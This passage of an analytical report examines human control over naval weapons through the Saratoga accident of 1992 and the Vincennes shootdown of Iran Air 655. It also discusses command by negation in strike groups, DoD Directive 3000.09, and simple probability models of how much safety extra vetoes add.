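In 1992, the aircraft carrier USS *Saratoga* fired two live missiles during a drill while in the Mediterranean for a NATO exercise. On the evening of October 1, the officer in charge of its combat direction center arranged a simulated missile attack on three ships that were playing the enemy, including the Turkish ship *Muavenet*, about three miles away. The officer did not make sure that the missile crew knew it was a drill. Several of the crew were asleep when the tactical action officer had them woken at about 11:30 p.m.

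The Naval Safety Command (formerly the Naval Safety Center) drew on the Navy's court of inquiry to reconstruct the next few minutes, including the "arm and tune" exchange described earlier.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:52 | The operator of the target console sends three ship tracks to the missile mount |
| 23:53 | The operator asks for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles, and the tactical action officer approves |
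| 23:54 | A radar operator in the mount asks, "Is this the real thing?" The console operator replies that it is, without checking |
| About 23:55 | A sailor sets the switches on the launcher from "inhibit" to "arm" |
| 00:02 | The tactical action officer asks how soon the missiles will be ready |
| 00:03 | The tactical action officer gives the "free and take" order |
| 00:04:41 | The first missile leaves the launcher, followed two seconds later by another |

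When the console operator reported the launch, the response was "What do you mean, birds away?!" The missiles struck *Muavenet*'s bridge seventeen seconds after launch. They killed five people, including the captain, and seriously injured thirteen.

The missile crew had learned that "arm and tune" was an order used only for real firing, but neither the tactical action officer nor the ship's weapons coordinator understood this. The officers thought they were continuing a drill, while each new order made the sailors more certain that they were at war. Only one of the four officers directly involved had attended a formal school for the job, and that school had not taught the vital steps in using the weapon.

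More than eleven minutes passed between the permission to arm and the launch, which was plenty of time to stop. The tactical action officer could have halted the sequence at any point but did not know there was anything to halt. The sailor at the launcher removed a physical safeguard because it seemed correct to do so. The radar operator asked the right question, but the mount's circuits reached only the console operator, who had the same mistaken belief.

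The court of inquiry thought the captain and the officer in charge of the center should both have been directly involved, so that they could countermand a mistaken order. It recommended controls that would give the tactical action officer and weapons coordinator "command by negation" over self-defense weapons, meaning they could forbid a shot. It also recommended that operators repeat orders back. Repeating "arm and tune" would not have exposed the error by itself, since everyone heard the same words but understood them differently. The court therefore also called for standard terms and separate checklists for drills and real firings.

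Written orders had not prevented the problem either. *Saratoga*'s battle orders required the ship to keep its normal wartime watch, but its doctrine for the combat direction center did not require anyone at the target console during that watch. The court concluded that an operator who had been at the console all along would have known about the drill. An inspector had ranked the center first among the carriers he had visited.

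A rule requiring the captain's personal approval for every launch might have saved *Muavenet*, but it would have made it even harder for *Stark* to defend itself. Since neither ship had Aegis, the two accidents provide evidence about how people delegate and understand authority, but little evidence about the reliability of Aegis controls.

### Why more vetoes may add little safety

Simple arithmetic shows when giving more people the power to stop a shot makes a mistaken one much less likely. The numbers below are illustrative and were not measured on any crew.

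Suppose that any one checker can stop a mistaken engagement, and that each misses the mistake with probability 0.1. If their misses are independent, three checkers all miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 1,000 mistaken engagements. Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases a shared fault, such as a wrong label in the common database, deceives all of them. The probability that everyone misses the mistake becomes

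P = s + (1 − s)mⁿ

where s is the probability of the shared fault, m is each person's chance of missing the mistake when there is no such fault, and n is the number of checkers.

| Checkers | All miss it, no shared fault | All miss it, 5% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

With the shared fault, adding a second checker helps a lot, but adding a fourth does almost nothing. Reducing the shared fault from 5 percent to 1 percent would help much more, lowering the figure for three checkers to about 1.1 percent. One way to reduce it is to use evidence from outside the shared database, such as a fighter pilot's report.

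Each extra person who can veto a shot makes it more likely that a justified one will be stopped by mistake. If three independent checkers each wrongly block 2 percent of justified engagements, together they will block about 5.9 percent. Against a sea-skimming missile, the resulting delay could lead to the loss of the ship.

Real crews are unlikely to fit either column exactly. Operators share some but not all of their information and expectations, so their errors can be partly related. A confident report from one person can also make the next less willing to object. The model leaves out this pressure and the time each check takes.

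### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs the design and use of weapons like Aegis. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a human must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously, so a person need not approve each shot.

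The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. That is reasonable for a policy covering many different weapons, but it leaves an Aegis captain with no minimum time or amount of evidence for adequate supervision.

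The directive classifies weapons largely by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive does not mention Aegis, but by its definitions Auto SM appears to be semi-autonomous, since a person still orders the engagement, and Auto-Special appears to be operator-supervised and autonomous.

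New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior defense officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against very fast attacks or attacks by many weapons at once. The exemption covers "materiel" targets, a term the directive takes from the Pentagon's dictionary. The directive does not explain how the exemption applies to an aircraft with a pilot aboard.

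The exemption removes only the extra senior review. The system must still pass a legal review and realistic testing, and its operators need training in what it can and cannot do. The controls must make clear which actions the machine performs and which the operator performs, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Commanders who want to use an exempt system for another purpose need specific approval.

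These requirements for a veto are sensible, but meeting them does not guarantee that a crew can use one. A working stop control may satisfy the definition of a supervised system even if the operator has almost no time to use it. The public cannot easily check how the Pentagon handles such cases. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department had disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

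The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, amended it in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, or by September 3, followed by annual reviews. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that respect the chain of command. In a letter released by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against any revision that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. No revised text had become public by early December 2026, though the Pentagon may have completed one without publicizing it.

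## Command by negation in the strike group

Under command by negation, subordinates act on their own initiative and report what they are doing, and their superior intervenes only to forbid an action. The Navy applies this principle to a whole strike group, an aircraft carrier and the cruisers and destroyers that sail with it. Captains can also use it within a single ship, as Captain Will Rogers did aboard *Vincennes* in 1988. The *Saratoga* court of inquiry recommended it for one ship's self-defense weapons.

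### Dividing up the fight

The Navy calls the larger arrangement composite warfare doctrine. According to *JP 3-32*, the U.S. military's joint doctrine for maritime operations, the officer in tactical command of a force can assign its defense to a composite warfare commander, who assigns each kind of threat to a separate warfare commander. In a strike group operating alone, the admiral commonly fills both senior positions. The air and missile defense commander is often the captain of an Aegis cruiser. Other commanders handle submarines, surface ships and strikes on land, and *IW Has a Seat at the Table* (Fisher, 2020) describes a commander for information warfare. One person can handle both submarines and surface ships if the workload is manageable.

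Warfare commanders can start an action without asking permission, but coordinators, who manage shared resources such as helicopters, only carry out tasks that others give them. A destroyer may work for several warfare commanders at once, hunting a submarine for one while standing ready to shoot down missiles for another, but only one commander may direct its movements.

The U.S. Navy's *NDP 6*, an older publication on command and control, defines command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action. In those terms, the admiral delegates much of the command of air defense but keeps the control. The officer in tactical command retains more authority over attacks against land targets, where there is usually more time to decide.

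### Where the doctrine came from

*CWC Revisited* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1986) recounts the doctrine's history. Its author, Captain P. J. Doerr, had commanded a destroyer squadron under it. For decades, the Navy had put one officer, "Alpha Whiskey," in charge of a force's air defense. After Vietnam, group commanders concentrated on air strikes and informally left submarines and surface ships to the carrier, where fairly junior officers tracked them with little senior guidance. In the late 1970s, Captain Stuart Landersman, the first head of the Pacific Fleet's tactical training group, extended the air-defense arrangement to anti-submarine and anti-surface warfare so that experienced officers would run them.

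The other reason was speed. Doerr expected a war with the Soviet Union to involve several carriers fighting across most of the Norwegian Sea or a large part of the northwest Pacific. Fast weapons would leave "tens of minutes" for decisions, and no single person could direct everything in detail, even with a good staff and computers. CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, likewise says the purpose was a command structure that could react quickly and survive.

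Doerr thought that Pacific Fleet exercises in 1981, 1983 and 1985 had validated the doctrine, as far as the exercise reports could show, but he admitted that the Navy had seldom tried it in realistic conditions. In small groups it often produced too much organization and delegation, and many officers believed that a good commander could handle a carrier and five escorts with his own staff. Doerr expected limited wars to require major changes, with the admiral perhaps keeping some functions. His doubts about small groups are relevant today because a strike group with one carrier resembles them more than it resembles the fleet he had in mind.

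The doctrine also caused disputes over who was in charge. The Marine Corps Association's *MAGTF Warlords* complained that in Grenada and Beirut the doctrine had shifted authority from the commander of the amphibious force to the composite warfare commander.

### One engagement, step by step

*JP 3-32* requires the subordinate to act "without delay" and keep the superior informed. It does not specify a time limit or wording for an objection. The imaginary engagement below combines these rules with Eyer's description of a strike group in his Station HYPO commentary.

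1. Before nightfall, the admiral issues instructions for the night. The air and missile defense commander, now spelled "Alfa Whiskey" on the radio, sets the conditions under which ships may fire.
2. A destroyer detects an aircraft 60 km away, approaching at 250 m/s. Its team takes a minute to judge the aircraft hostile.
3. The destroyer's tactical action officer announces on the air-defense circuit that the ship intends to engage the track.
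4. Alfa Whiskey's team hears the announcement. So do other ships on the circuit and the admiral's watch officers on the carrier, whose call sign is "Alfa Bravo."
5. No one objects, and the destroyer prepares to fire. Aegis automatically challenges the aircraft in Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF that only friendly forces can answer. According to Eyer, a valid reply blocks the shot.
6. The destroyer fires and reports the result.

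If Alfa Whiskey had ordered the destroyer to engage, the admiral's staff would have learned from that order what was about to happen. Either way, a superior who wanted to stop the shot would do best to say "hold fire," which also covers missiles already in flight. A listener who says "that might be a friendly" gives useful evidence but not an order, so someone with authority still has to act on it.

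The time available for an objection before launch is

W = (R − r)/v − r/u − a

where R is the distance at which the ship detects the target, r is the distance at which it plans to intercept it, v and u are the speeds of the target and the interceptor, and a is the time the crew takes to identify the target and announce the engagement. The table uses an interceptor speed of 1,000 m/s, as before. The times for identification and announcement are also assumptions.

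| Target | Detected at | Intercept at | Latest launch | Crew announces at | Time to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 250 m/s | 60 km | 20 km | 140 s | 60 s | 80 s |
| Missile, 300 m/s | 25 km | 5 km | 62 s | 20 s | 42 s |
| Missile, 800 m/s | 25 km | 5 km | 20 s | 20 s | 0 s |

If a superior needs 30 seconds to hear the report, check a display and speak, and the ship needs another 10 to respond, the superior can stop the shot at the aircraft with 40 seconds to spare. The margin shrinks to two seconds for the slower missile, and for the faster one the objection comes too late. The admiral can therefore control the response to the fastest threats only through the decision made before nightfall.

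Command by negation is easier for slower decisions, such as moving a ship. A captain can send a message that begins "UNODIR," short for "unless otherwise directed," and the admiral may have hours to answer.

### The battle watch captain

The admiral has to sleep and cannot follow every circuit, so a battle watch captain on the admiral's staff monitors the whole strike group from the carrier's flag command center. Eyer writes that either officer can stop an engagement "with a word."

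Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), then serving in Carrier Strike Group Eight, describe a hypothetical night when this officer would have to act. The admiral and the information warfare commander have gone to bed because detection seems unlikely. Then two warfare commanders lose their satellite voice circuits, a destroyer picks up an enemy search radar, and intelligence shows signs of a missile launch. The battle watch captain and a force tactical action officer have perhaps a few minutes to work out whether the enemy has found the entire force, whether someone is jamming the radios, and whether to turn on radars that would reveal the ships' positions. They also have to ask whether anyone has called the information warfare commander.

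In response, the strike group created another watch officer, an information warfare tactical action officer, with written authority to act for that commander. Standing orders set out the officer's powers, including when to depart from existing guidance. Night orders adapted them to the situation, and pre-planned responses authorized certain actions in advance. To qualify, candidates stood five watches under instruction in the job, plus two at each position below it, and passed an oral board.

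Bailey and colleagues report that these officers gave their commander more options and more time to decide, including in combat in the Red Sea. They were assessing their own idea and give no measurements, though they say another strike group's staff documented the gains during a major exercise. Public accounts describe a battle watch captain's powers in less detail. The officer on watch may be junior to the cruiser captain whose decision is in question, which makes it harder to say "hold fire."

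### Direction, negation and mission-type orders

The three main styles of command differ most clearly in what a subordinate does when the superior is silent.

| | Command by direction | Command by negation | Mission-type orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the superior gives in advance | Detailed instructions | Responsibility for a function, with plans and limits | A task and its purpose |
| What the subordinate does if the superior is silent | Waits | Goes ahead | Goes ahead if the action serves the purpose |
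| Why the subordinate reports | To get the next order | To give the superior a chance to object | To keep others informed when possible |
| Main weakness | Slow, and easily overloads the superior | A mistake goes ahead if no one objects | Units may duplicate or disrupt one another's work |

Higgins (1996), in *Future Warfare and the Viability of Command by Negation*, treated command by negation and mission-type orders as one approach and contrasted it with "command by detail." Higgins, a Navy officer studying at the Naval War College, thought detailed control coordinated forces better but discouraged initiative. *JP 3-32* also links the two decentralized styles. In practice, a strike group combines both with detailed control. The admiral may explain the purpose of an operation, leave its air defense to Alfa Whiskey, and still tell a particular ship where to go.

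### How far it resembles supervising a machine

Command by negation works much like an Auto-Special rule. In both cases, action goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it, so a distracted supervisor has the same effect as one who agrees. When the two are combined, a destroyer's crew may be supervising an automatic rule while Alfa Whiskey supervises the destroyer and the admiral supervises Alfa Whiskey, and the ship can fire a missile without anyone having approved that particular shot.

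Unlike a doctrine statement, a tactical action officer can explain why a track looks hostile, admit to being unsure, or ask for a decision. Asking for a decision turns command by negation back into command by direction for that engagement. The officer can also refuse to fire when the conditions set in advance no longer make sense.

These abilities help only if people have time to use them and do. A tactical action officer who sounds certain may talk a doubtful superior out of objecting, while an automatic rule at least follows its written conditions.

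### Three conditions for a useful veto

The superior needs a good enough picture of the situation. Bailey and colleagues found that their commander was usually available but not always well informed. The staff had to develop several new displays and find ways for the commander to listen to radio circuits in compartments that lacked them. Even on a modern carrier, then, an admiral does not automatically know what a warfare commander knows. Like any second checker, the carrier's staff adds more protection when it has separate information, such as which of the carrier's aircraft are returning to land.

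The admiral also needs time to object. Doerr's "tens of minutes" were for directing a large battle and allow for discussion, but the examples above leave between zero and 80 seconds. Command by negation can therefore give the admiral real control over how the group fights but very little over individual shots.

The superior must be willing to interrupt as well. Suppose the admiral considers the loss of a destroyer four times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, and expects to lose the destroyer if it holds fire against a real attack. If p is the probability that the target is friendly, stopping the shot makes sense only when

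p > 4(1 − p)

or when p is above 80 percent. If the ship's other defenses would stop three out of four attackers, the threshold falls to 50 percent. An admiral with moderate doubts may thus have good reason to stay silent, particularly early in an attack, when little is clear. Willingness and time are separate problems, though. In December 2024 about five minutes passed without an order that stopped *Gettysburg* from firing on American jets.

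### Silence and consent

The most serious objection is that subordinates may take silence as consent. An admiral who says nothing may agree, but may also be asleep, busy with another track or cut off by a failed radio, and the ship's crew cannot tell which. Other listeners may stay quiet too, each assuming that someone better informed would have spoken. A force could fix this by requiring superiors to answer "no objection" before a ship fires, but the ship would then have to wait for permission, and an enemy who jammed the circuit could keep it from defending itself.

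Schaub (2017), an Army major at the Naval War College, makes a different objection in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*. He argues that command by negation is too centralized. In his view, it relies on communications networks to give superiors enough information to overrule people closer to the problem, and it implies that every action needs approval, which erodes trust. He wanted the Navy to remove the term from its doctrine and fully adopt mission-type orders.

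Part of this argument fails, since *JP 3-32* tells subordinates to act without delay and does not make them wait for approval. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had dismissed such differences between the services in 2012 as "phrasing choices." Schaub is more persuasive when he argues that officers who know an admiral can see their every move may get into the habit of looking for a sign of agreement before acting. He does not measure how often this happens, however, and Doerr had already rejected the claim that the doctrine inhibits initiative, pointing out that warfare commanders leave much of the execution to individual ships.

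Defenders reply that central control would be slower and more fragile. If every ship needed the admiral's approval, ships facing simultaneous attacks would have to wait their turn, and one damaged flagship or jammed circuit could stop the whole force from firing. *JP 3-32* treats command by negation as especially important when an enemy is disrupting communications. This is a good argument for letting ships act alone, but it also means that the veto is weakest when the Navy most values the doctrine, because a ship that has lost contact with the admiral cannot receive an objection.

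Higgins predicted in 1996 that command by negation would not survive, because better networks would tempt senior officers to direct everything themselves. It has survived, and the debate in 2025 was mostly about how to make it work. Eyer asked why no one above *Gettysburg* had intervened. Naval Aviation News (2025) described a program that puts officers with long experience in the E-2, the carrier's radar plane, on the air and missile defense commander's ship. They can qualify there as force air-defense coordinators, which gives the team someone who knows how the carrier's aircraft behave. Captain Paul Nickell, a former Naval War College professor, wanted a broader change. He argued that the Navy has manuals for its ships, weapons and procedures but none for the moment "when everything goes wrong," and called for a new doctrine publication on how sailors should think in combat (State of the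 Nation Now, *To Win Fight We Must First Win Mind*, 2025).

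## The Vincennes investigation of 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The incident produced the fullest public record of how an Aegis team reasons in combat. The airliner, an Airbus A300, was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) combined the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then reviewed the findings and attached their own opinions.

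The tapes recorded what the radar measured and which buttons most operators pressed, so investigators could compare the data with what people remembered. They could not recover the console actions of the captain, the tactical action officer or the senior air-defense officer, so they had only testimony for those three.

### Seven minutes

*Vincennes* had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late. The table gives times in Greenwich Mean Time, distances in nautical miles (1.85 km) and altitudes in feet, the units the crew used.

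| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the aircraft over the runway; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The computers change its track number from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 fighter; a gun jams |
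| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells the task force commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, operators report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

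Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers had about four minutes' warning by Crist's count, or three minutes and 40 seconds by Fogarty's, and less than a minute to decide. Counting back from the turn of the key, Fogarty's figure puts the start of that warning at 06:50:25, the minute in which the crew began calling the aircraft an F-14. Rogers therefore never had a chance to judge the track without that label. According to Crist, the first thing Rogers learned about the track was that an F-14 was approaching and not answering.

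### The coordinator's seat

Rogers had rearranged the air-defense watch on the way to the Gulf. *Vincennes* was to coordinate air defense for the whole task force, a role with the call sign "Golf Whiskey." Rogers gave that job to his best air-defense officer, who sat beside him, and also made him his main adviser on the ship's own air defense. The tactical action officer concentrated on the surface battle. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the position, took over as the ship's air-defense coordinator.

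Fogarty concluded that the new arrangement left the ship's coordinator acting largely as a console operator. It also overloaded the senior officer, who had to run air defense for both the ship and the force while reporting the air and surface battles to the task force commander by radio. Crist said the change "in effect denied a double check" on information from the air-defense consoles. Of the two coordinators, the ship's coordinator lacked the experience to challenge a report, and the senior officer had little time to examine it. Crist did not think Rogers could have foreseen this, because the team had practiced the arrangement in drills.

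The tapes show the ship's coordinator struggling with the equipment. As the aircraft came within 20 miles, the missile system supervisor began requesting a radar to guide the missiles, pressing the button more than 20 times. The requests failed because the coordinator had not completed the authorization. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" when the console required a choice of weapon, and did not find the right button until three seconds after Rogers turned the key. These mistakes suggest that the coordinator had little attention left for assessing the track, though they did not cause the shooting.

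### The identification supervisor's reading

The crew labeled the aircraft an F-14 mainly because of a single IFF reading. Military transponders can reply in Mode II, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 sent only Mode III code 6760.

The identification supervisor had a separate readout for interrogating aircraft by hand. It displayed replies from a chosen distance, called the range gate. After the operator selected a track, the gate did not move with it.

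1. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas, with the range gate over the airfield.
2. The supervisor kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved toward the ship, but the gate stayed where it was.
3. A military aircraft on the ground probably replied to the interrogation with Mode II code 1100.
4. That code appeared on the readout while the supervisor had Flight 655 selected.
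5. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100, so the supervisor announced a possible F-14.

At 300 knots, an aircraft covers 7.5 miles in 90 seconds, so the gate was soon well behind the airliner. The airfield was 87 km away, well below the ship's horizon, so the ship would not normally have received a reply from an aircraft on the ground there. But that morning, layers of air near the sea were trapping radio waves and carrying them far beyond the horizon, an effect called ducting. The tapes confirmed that ducting affected the ship's radar.

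Other evidence suggested that the Mode II reading was wrong. The main Aegis computers, which match each IFF reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655. The tactical information coordinator interrogated the aircraft again after the announcement and received only Mode III. But within the same minute, an operator had typed "F-14" beside the track on a large screen, and the senior air-defense officer had reported an inbound Iranian F-14 to the task force commander, both without the supervisor's qualifier "possible".

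The task force commander agreed that *Vincennes* could fire but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. His flagship had no working real-time data link, so he gave his approval without being able to check the identification.

The supervisor checked a list of commercial flights when the track first appeared but did not find Flight 655. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the Navy's history command, attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

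### Silence from the aircraft

The aircraft seemed more threatening because it did not answer the radio warnings. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, while Cox counted seven and three. In both counts, most of the warnings went out on the military frequency, which commercial aircraft would not answer, according to the task force's briefing.

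The ship's warnings on the international frequency gave a course and speed but not the aircraft's transponder code, so a pilot could not be sure which aircraft the ship meant. The airliner's crew was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers, and probably was not listening to the warnings. An Iranian patrol plane 64 miles to the west, which *Vincennes* addressed by type, answered and promised to stay away.

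The frigate USS *Sides* sent the last warning on the international frequency less than a minute before Rogers fired, and it included the aircraft's correct Mode III code, 6760. The code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, since a fighter could also use Mode III, but it gave the team another reason to check.

The electronic warfare operators detected no radar signals from the aircraft. The Airbus carried a weather radar, but its position and upward angle made the signal hard for the ship to pick up. A fighter can also fly with its radar off, so the operators could not tell from the lack of signals whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter.

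### The report of a descent

The tactical information coordinator's readout showed Flight 655 climbing steadily. Rogers heard correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles from the ship. The coordinator then began reporting on the command circuit that it was descending rapidly and gaining speed.

One coordinator used every pause on the circuit to remind the commanders about the aircraft during the gun battle, and was reportedly yelling by the end. Medical officers who advised the investigation thought the coordinator had taken on a leadership role because the ship's air-defense coordinator seemed weak. Only the senior watchstanders were supposed to use the circuit, but many other operators had joined it, and the load was so heavy that the crew had to switch between two channels.

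Fogarty suggested that the error could have happened if the coordinator swapped range and altitude on the display, or called out only ranges and listeners took them for altitudes. Details in the testimony fit this explanation well. The coordinator recalled giving reports at 11 miles, possibly 10, and 9, and remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate someone would get by mistaking miles of range for thousands of feet.

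Three other operators supported the report of a descent, but Crowe was not sure they had reached that conclusion independently. Some of what they remembered may have happened after the missiles hit. Several people recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet before or at launch, but the aircraft did not pass through that altitude until it was falling, about 33 seconds after the first hit. The number of people who remembered a low altitude is therefore a poor measure of how many misread it before Rogers fired.

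### The senior air-defense officer

The large screens in the CIC could not show altitude in real time, but the officer beside Rogers had an altitude readout on the console in front of him. Looking at it twice would have shown that the aircraft was much too high for the reported descent and was climbing. Crist found that the officer made no attempt to check it.

The officer explained, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." He knew the operators, had found them reliable, and had no reason to doubt them. By Crist's account, in the final minute and 40 seconds the officer told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft had left its route and was diving toward the ship at increasing speed.

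His trust was generally reasonable. An officer who checked every number could not run air defense for a task force, and Crowe defended the crew by arguing that commanders must rely on their subordinates in battle. But Crowe also said that the senior officer or the ship's coordinator should confirm important reports, especially ones that change the picture just before the captain fires. The report that the aircraft was descending was one of these, and confirming it would have taken a few seconds.

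### The captain

Rogers focused his own display on the gunboats, which he considered the most immediate threat. At 06:50 one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment around the CIC. Rogers did not usually read the numerical display at his seat, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. Crist noted that the captain's use of command by negation made him depend even more on the officer beside him.

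When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held fire because the electronic warfare operators had found nothing to confirm that it was a fighter. At 380 knots, the flight from 20 miles to 10 takes 95 seconds, so the delay gave the team about that long to test the identification. Crowe explained that Rogers could not wait much past 10 miles without losing the chance of another shot.

Three things in those minutes might have changed Rogers's mind. An officer saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the investigation records no further discussion. Rogers also ordered a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft. A fighter pilot with a warning receiver might react to the signal, but airliners don't normally carry one. The senior air-defense officer thought the aircraft then veered toward the frigate USS *Montgomery*,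 although its recorded course changed by only a few degrees.

The third was the aircraft's position. Flight 655 was about 3.4 miles from the center of an air corridor 20 miles wide. Rogers believed that commercial pilots kept to the centerline, so the offset looked suspicious. One of the large screens showed the corridor as a single line, slightly out of place, with nothing to indicate its width.

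Rogers was partly responsible for the distraction of the gun battle. According to Cox, Rogers had earlier taken the ship 50 miles from its assigned station, and a superior had ordered it back. When gunboats fired near the ship's helicopter, he turned toward them again and entered Iranian waters. The task force commander did not know the ship was there when it opened fire. The first public version of the investigation omitted this, and Crowe initially told reporters that the ship had been in international waters. Fogarty found that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement, but other officers thought his aggressiveness had created the situation.

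### The change of track number

Rogers later offered another explanation for the reported descent. Dotterway (1992) uses interviews to describe his account in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*.

*Vincennes* had first numbered the airliner 4474. When *Sides* reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and did not alert the operators. About three minutes later, a British ship's link message used 4474 for an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers said he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" In his account, an operator typed in the old number and read out the data for the American jet, which was descending at high speed.

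The tapes provide some support for the idea that operators confused data from track 4474 with Flight 655's. At 06:52 an operator at one console selected track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two operators later remembered Flight 655 approaching at 445 or 450 knots, although it never exceeded about 385. Another recalled it at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, but it was at 8,400 feet.

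Fogarty rejected the idea of a track mix-up because the data link had never assigned number 4131 to two aircraft. This does not address Rogers's claim that someone looked up the old number, 4474, after it had been reassigned to another aircraft.

Rogers's explanation has other weaknesses. The tactical information coordinator, who reported a descent most insistently, remembered noticing the number change when the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. Track 4474 also disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after the five-second look, before the late reports that Crowe examined. The tapes do not show what, if anything, the operator at that console said aloud.

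Dotterway tested the account by plotting the recorded data. The correlation between range and altitude was −0.293 with the reading for track 4474 included and −0.997, almost a straight line, without it. This confirms that the reading belonged to a second aircraft, but not that Rogers heard that aircraft's altitude and mistook it for the airliner's. The evidence makes such a mix-up a plausible source of early confusion but a poor explanation for everything that followed, although Cox accepts the mix-up as fact.

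### What USS *Sides* knew

*Sides*, about 18 miles from *Vincennes*, tracked the same aircraft with its own radar. Its crew saw the climb and the Mode III code. Two operators judged it to be a commercial flight and said they had told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this. Another crew member described people in the CIC yelling that it was a commercial aircraft.

The ship's captain, Commander David Carlson, pointed his fire-control radar at the aircraft and saw no reaction. According to Cox, Carlson concluded it was an airliner but did not tell *Vincennes*, because he assumed the cruiser's Aegis radar gave it a better picture.

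The Fogarty report describes Carlson's judgment more narrowly, saying he considered the aircraft no threat because of its path past his ship, its lack of radar signals, earlier experience, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The last reason suggests he may have dismissed the danger without completely ruling out an F-14. Either view would have been useful to Rogers. The United States had no record of Iranian F-14s bombing ships, though Navy intelligence thought Iran might have modified them to do so.

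*Sides* could have provided an independent check because it had its own radar and a crew that was assessing the aircraft more calmly. But *Vincennes* had taken tactical control of *Sides* at about 06:51, so Carlson, the captain of *Sides*, would have had to contradict the crew directing his ship. *Vincennes* had the better radar, and its data were accurate, but Carlson wrongly assumed that its crew had interpreted them correctly.

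### Crist against Crowe

Crist and Crowe both thought Rogers had acted reasonably given what he knew, but they disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist wrote that the senior air-defense officer's last report "may have been pivotal." Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision. In his view, Rogers had almost no time left and faced an aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for him during a battle, gave off no identifying signals and ignored his warnings. Crowe argued that even an aircraft at 13,000 feet and climbing could have attacked the ship.

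The timing partly supports Crowe. He placed the first report of a descent only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. The tactical information coordinator remembered making the report when the aircraft was 11 miles away. According to the taped ranges, the aircraft reached that distance about five seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. But Rogers listed the descent among his reasons for firing, and other operators recalled hearing of it earlier.

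A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Each report changes the odds that an aircraft is an attacker:

new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂

where each L is how many times likelier a report is if the aircraft is an attacker than if it is an airliner. Suppose Rogers began at even odds, and that a military code and a descent were each ten times likelier with an attacker. Together they would raise the odds to 100 to 1. If he had instead heard no military code and a correct report of a steady climb, and a climb was five times likelier with an airliner, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 5. In that case the errors were decisive. But if the battle, the course and the silence had already put the odds at 20 to 1, a correct report would have left them at 4 to 1, and Rogers might still have fired.

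The formula also assumes that the reports are independent. If the coordinator reported a descent because he already believed the aircraft was an F-14, his report repeated the same mistaken identification to Rogers and added no evidence, so the odds should have stayed at 10 to 1.

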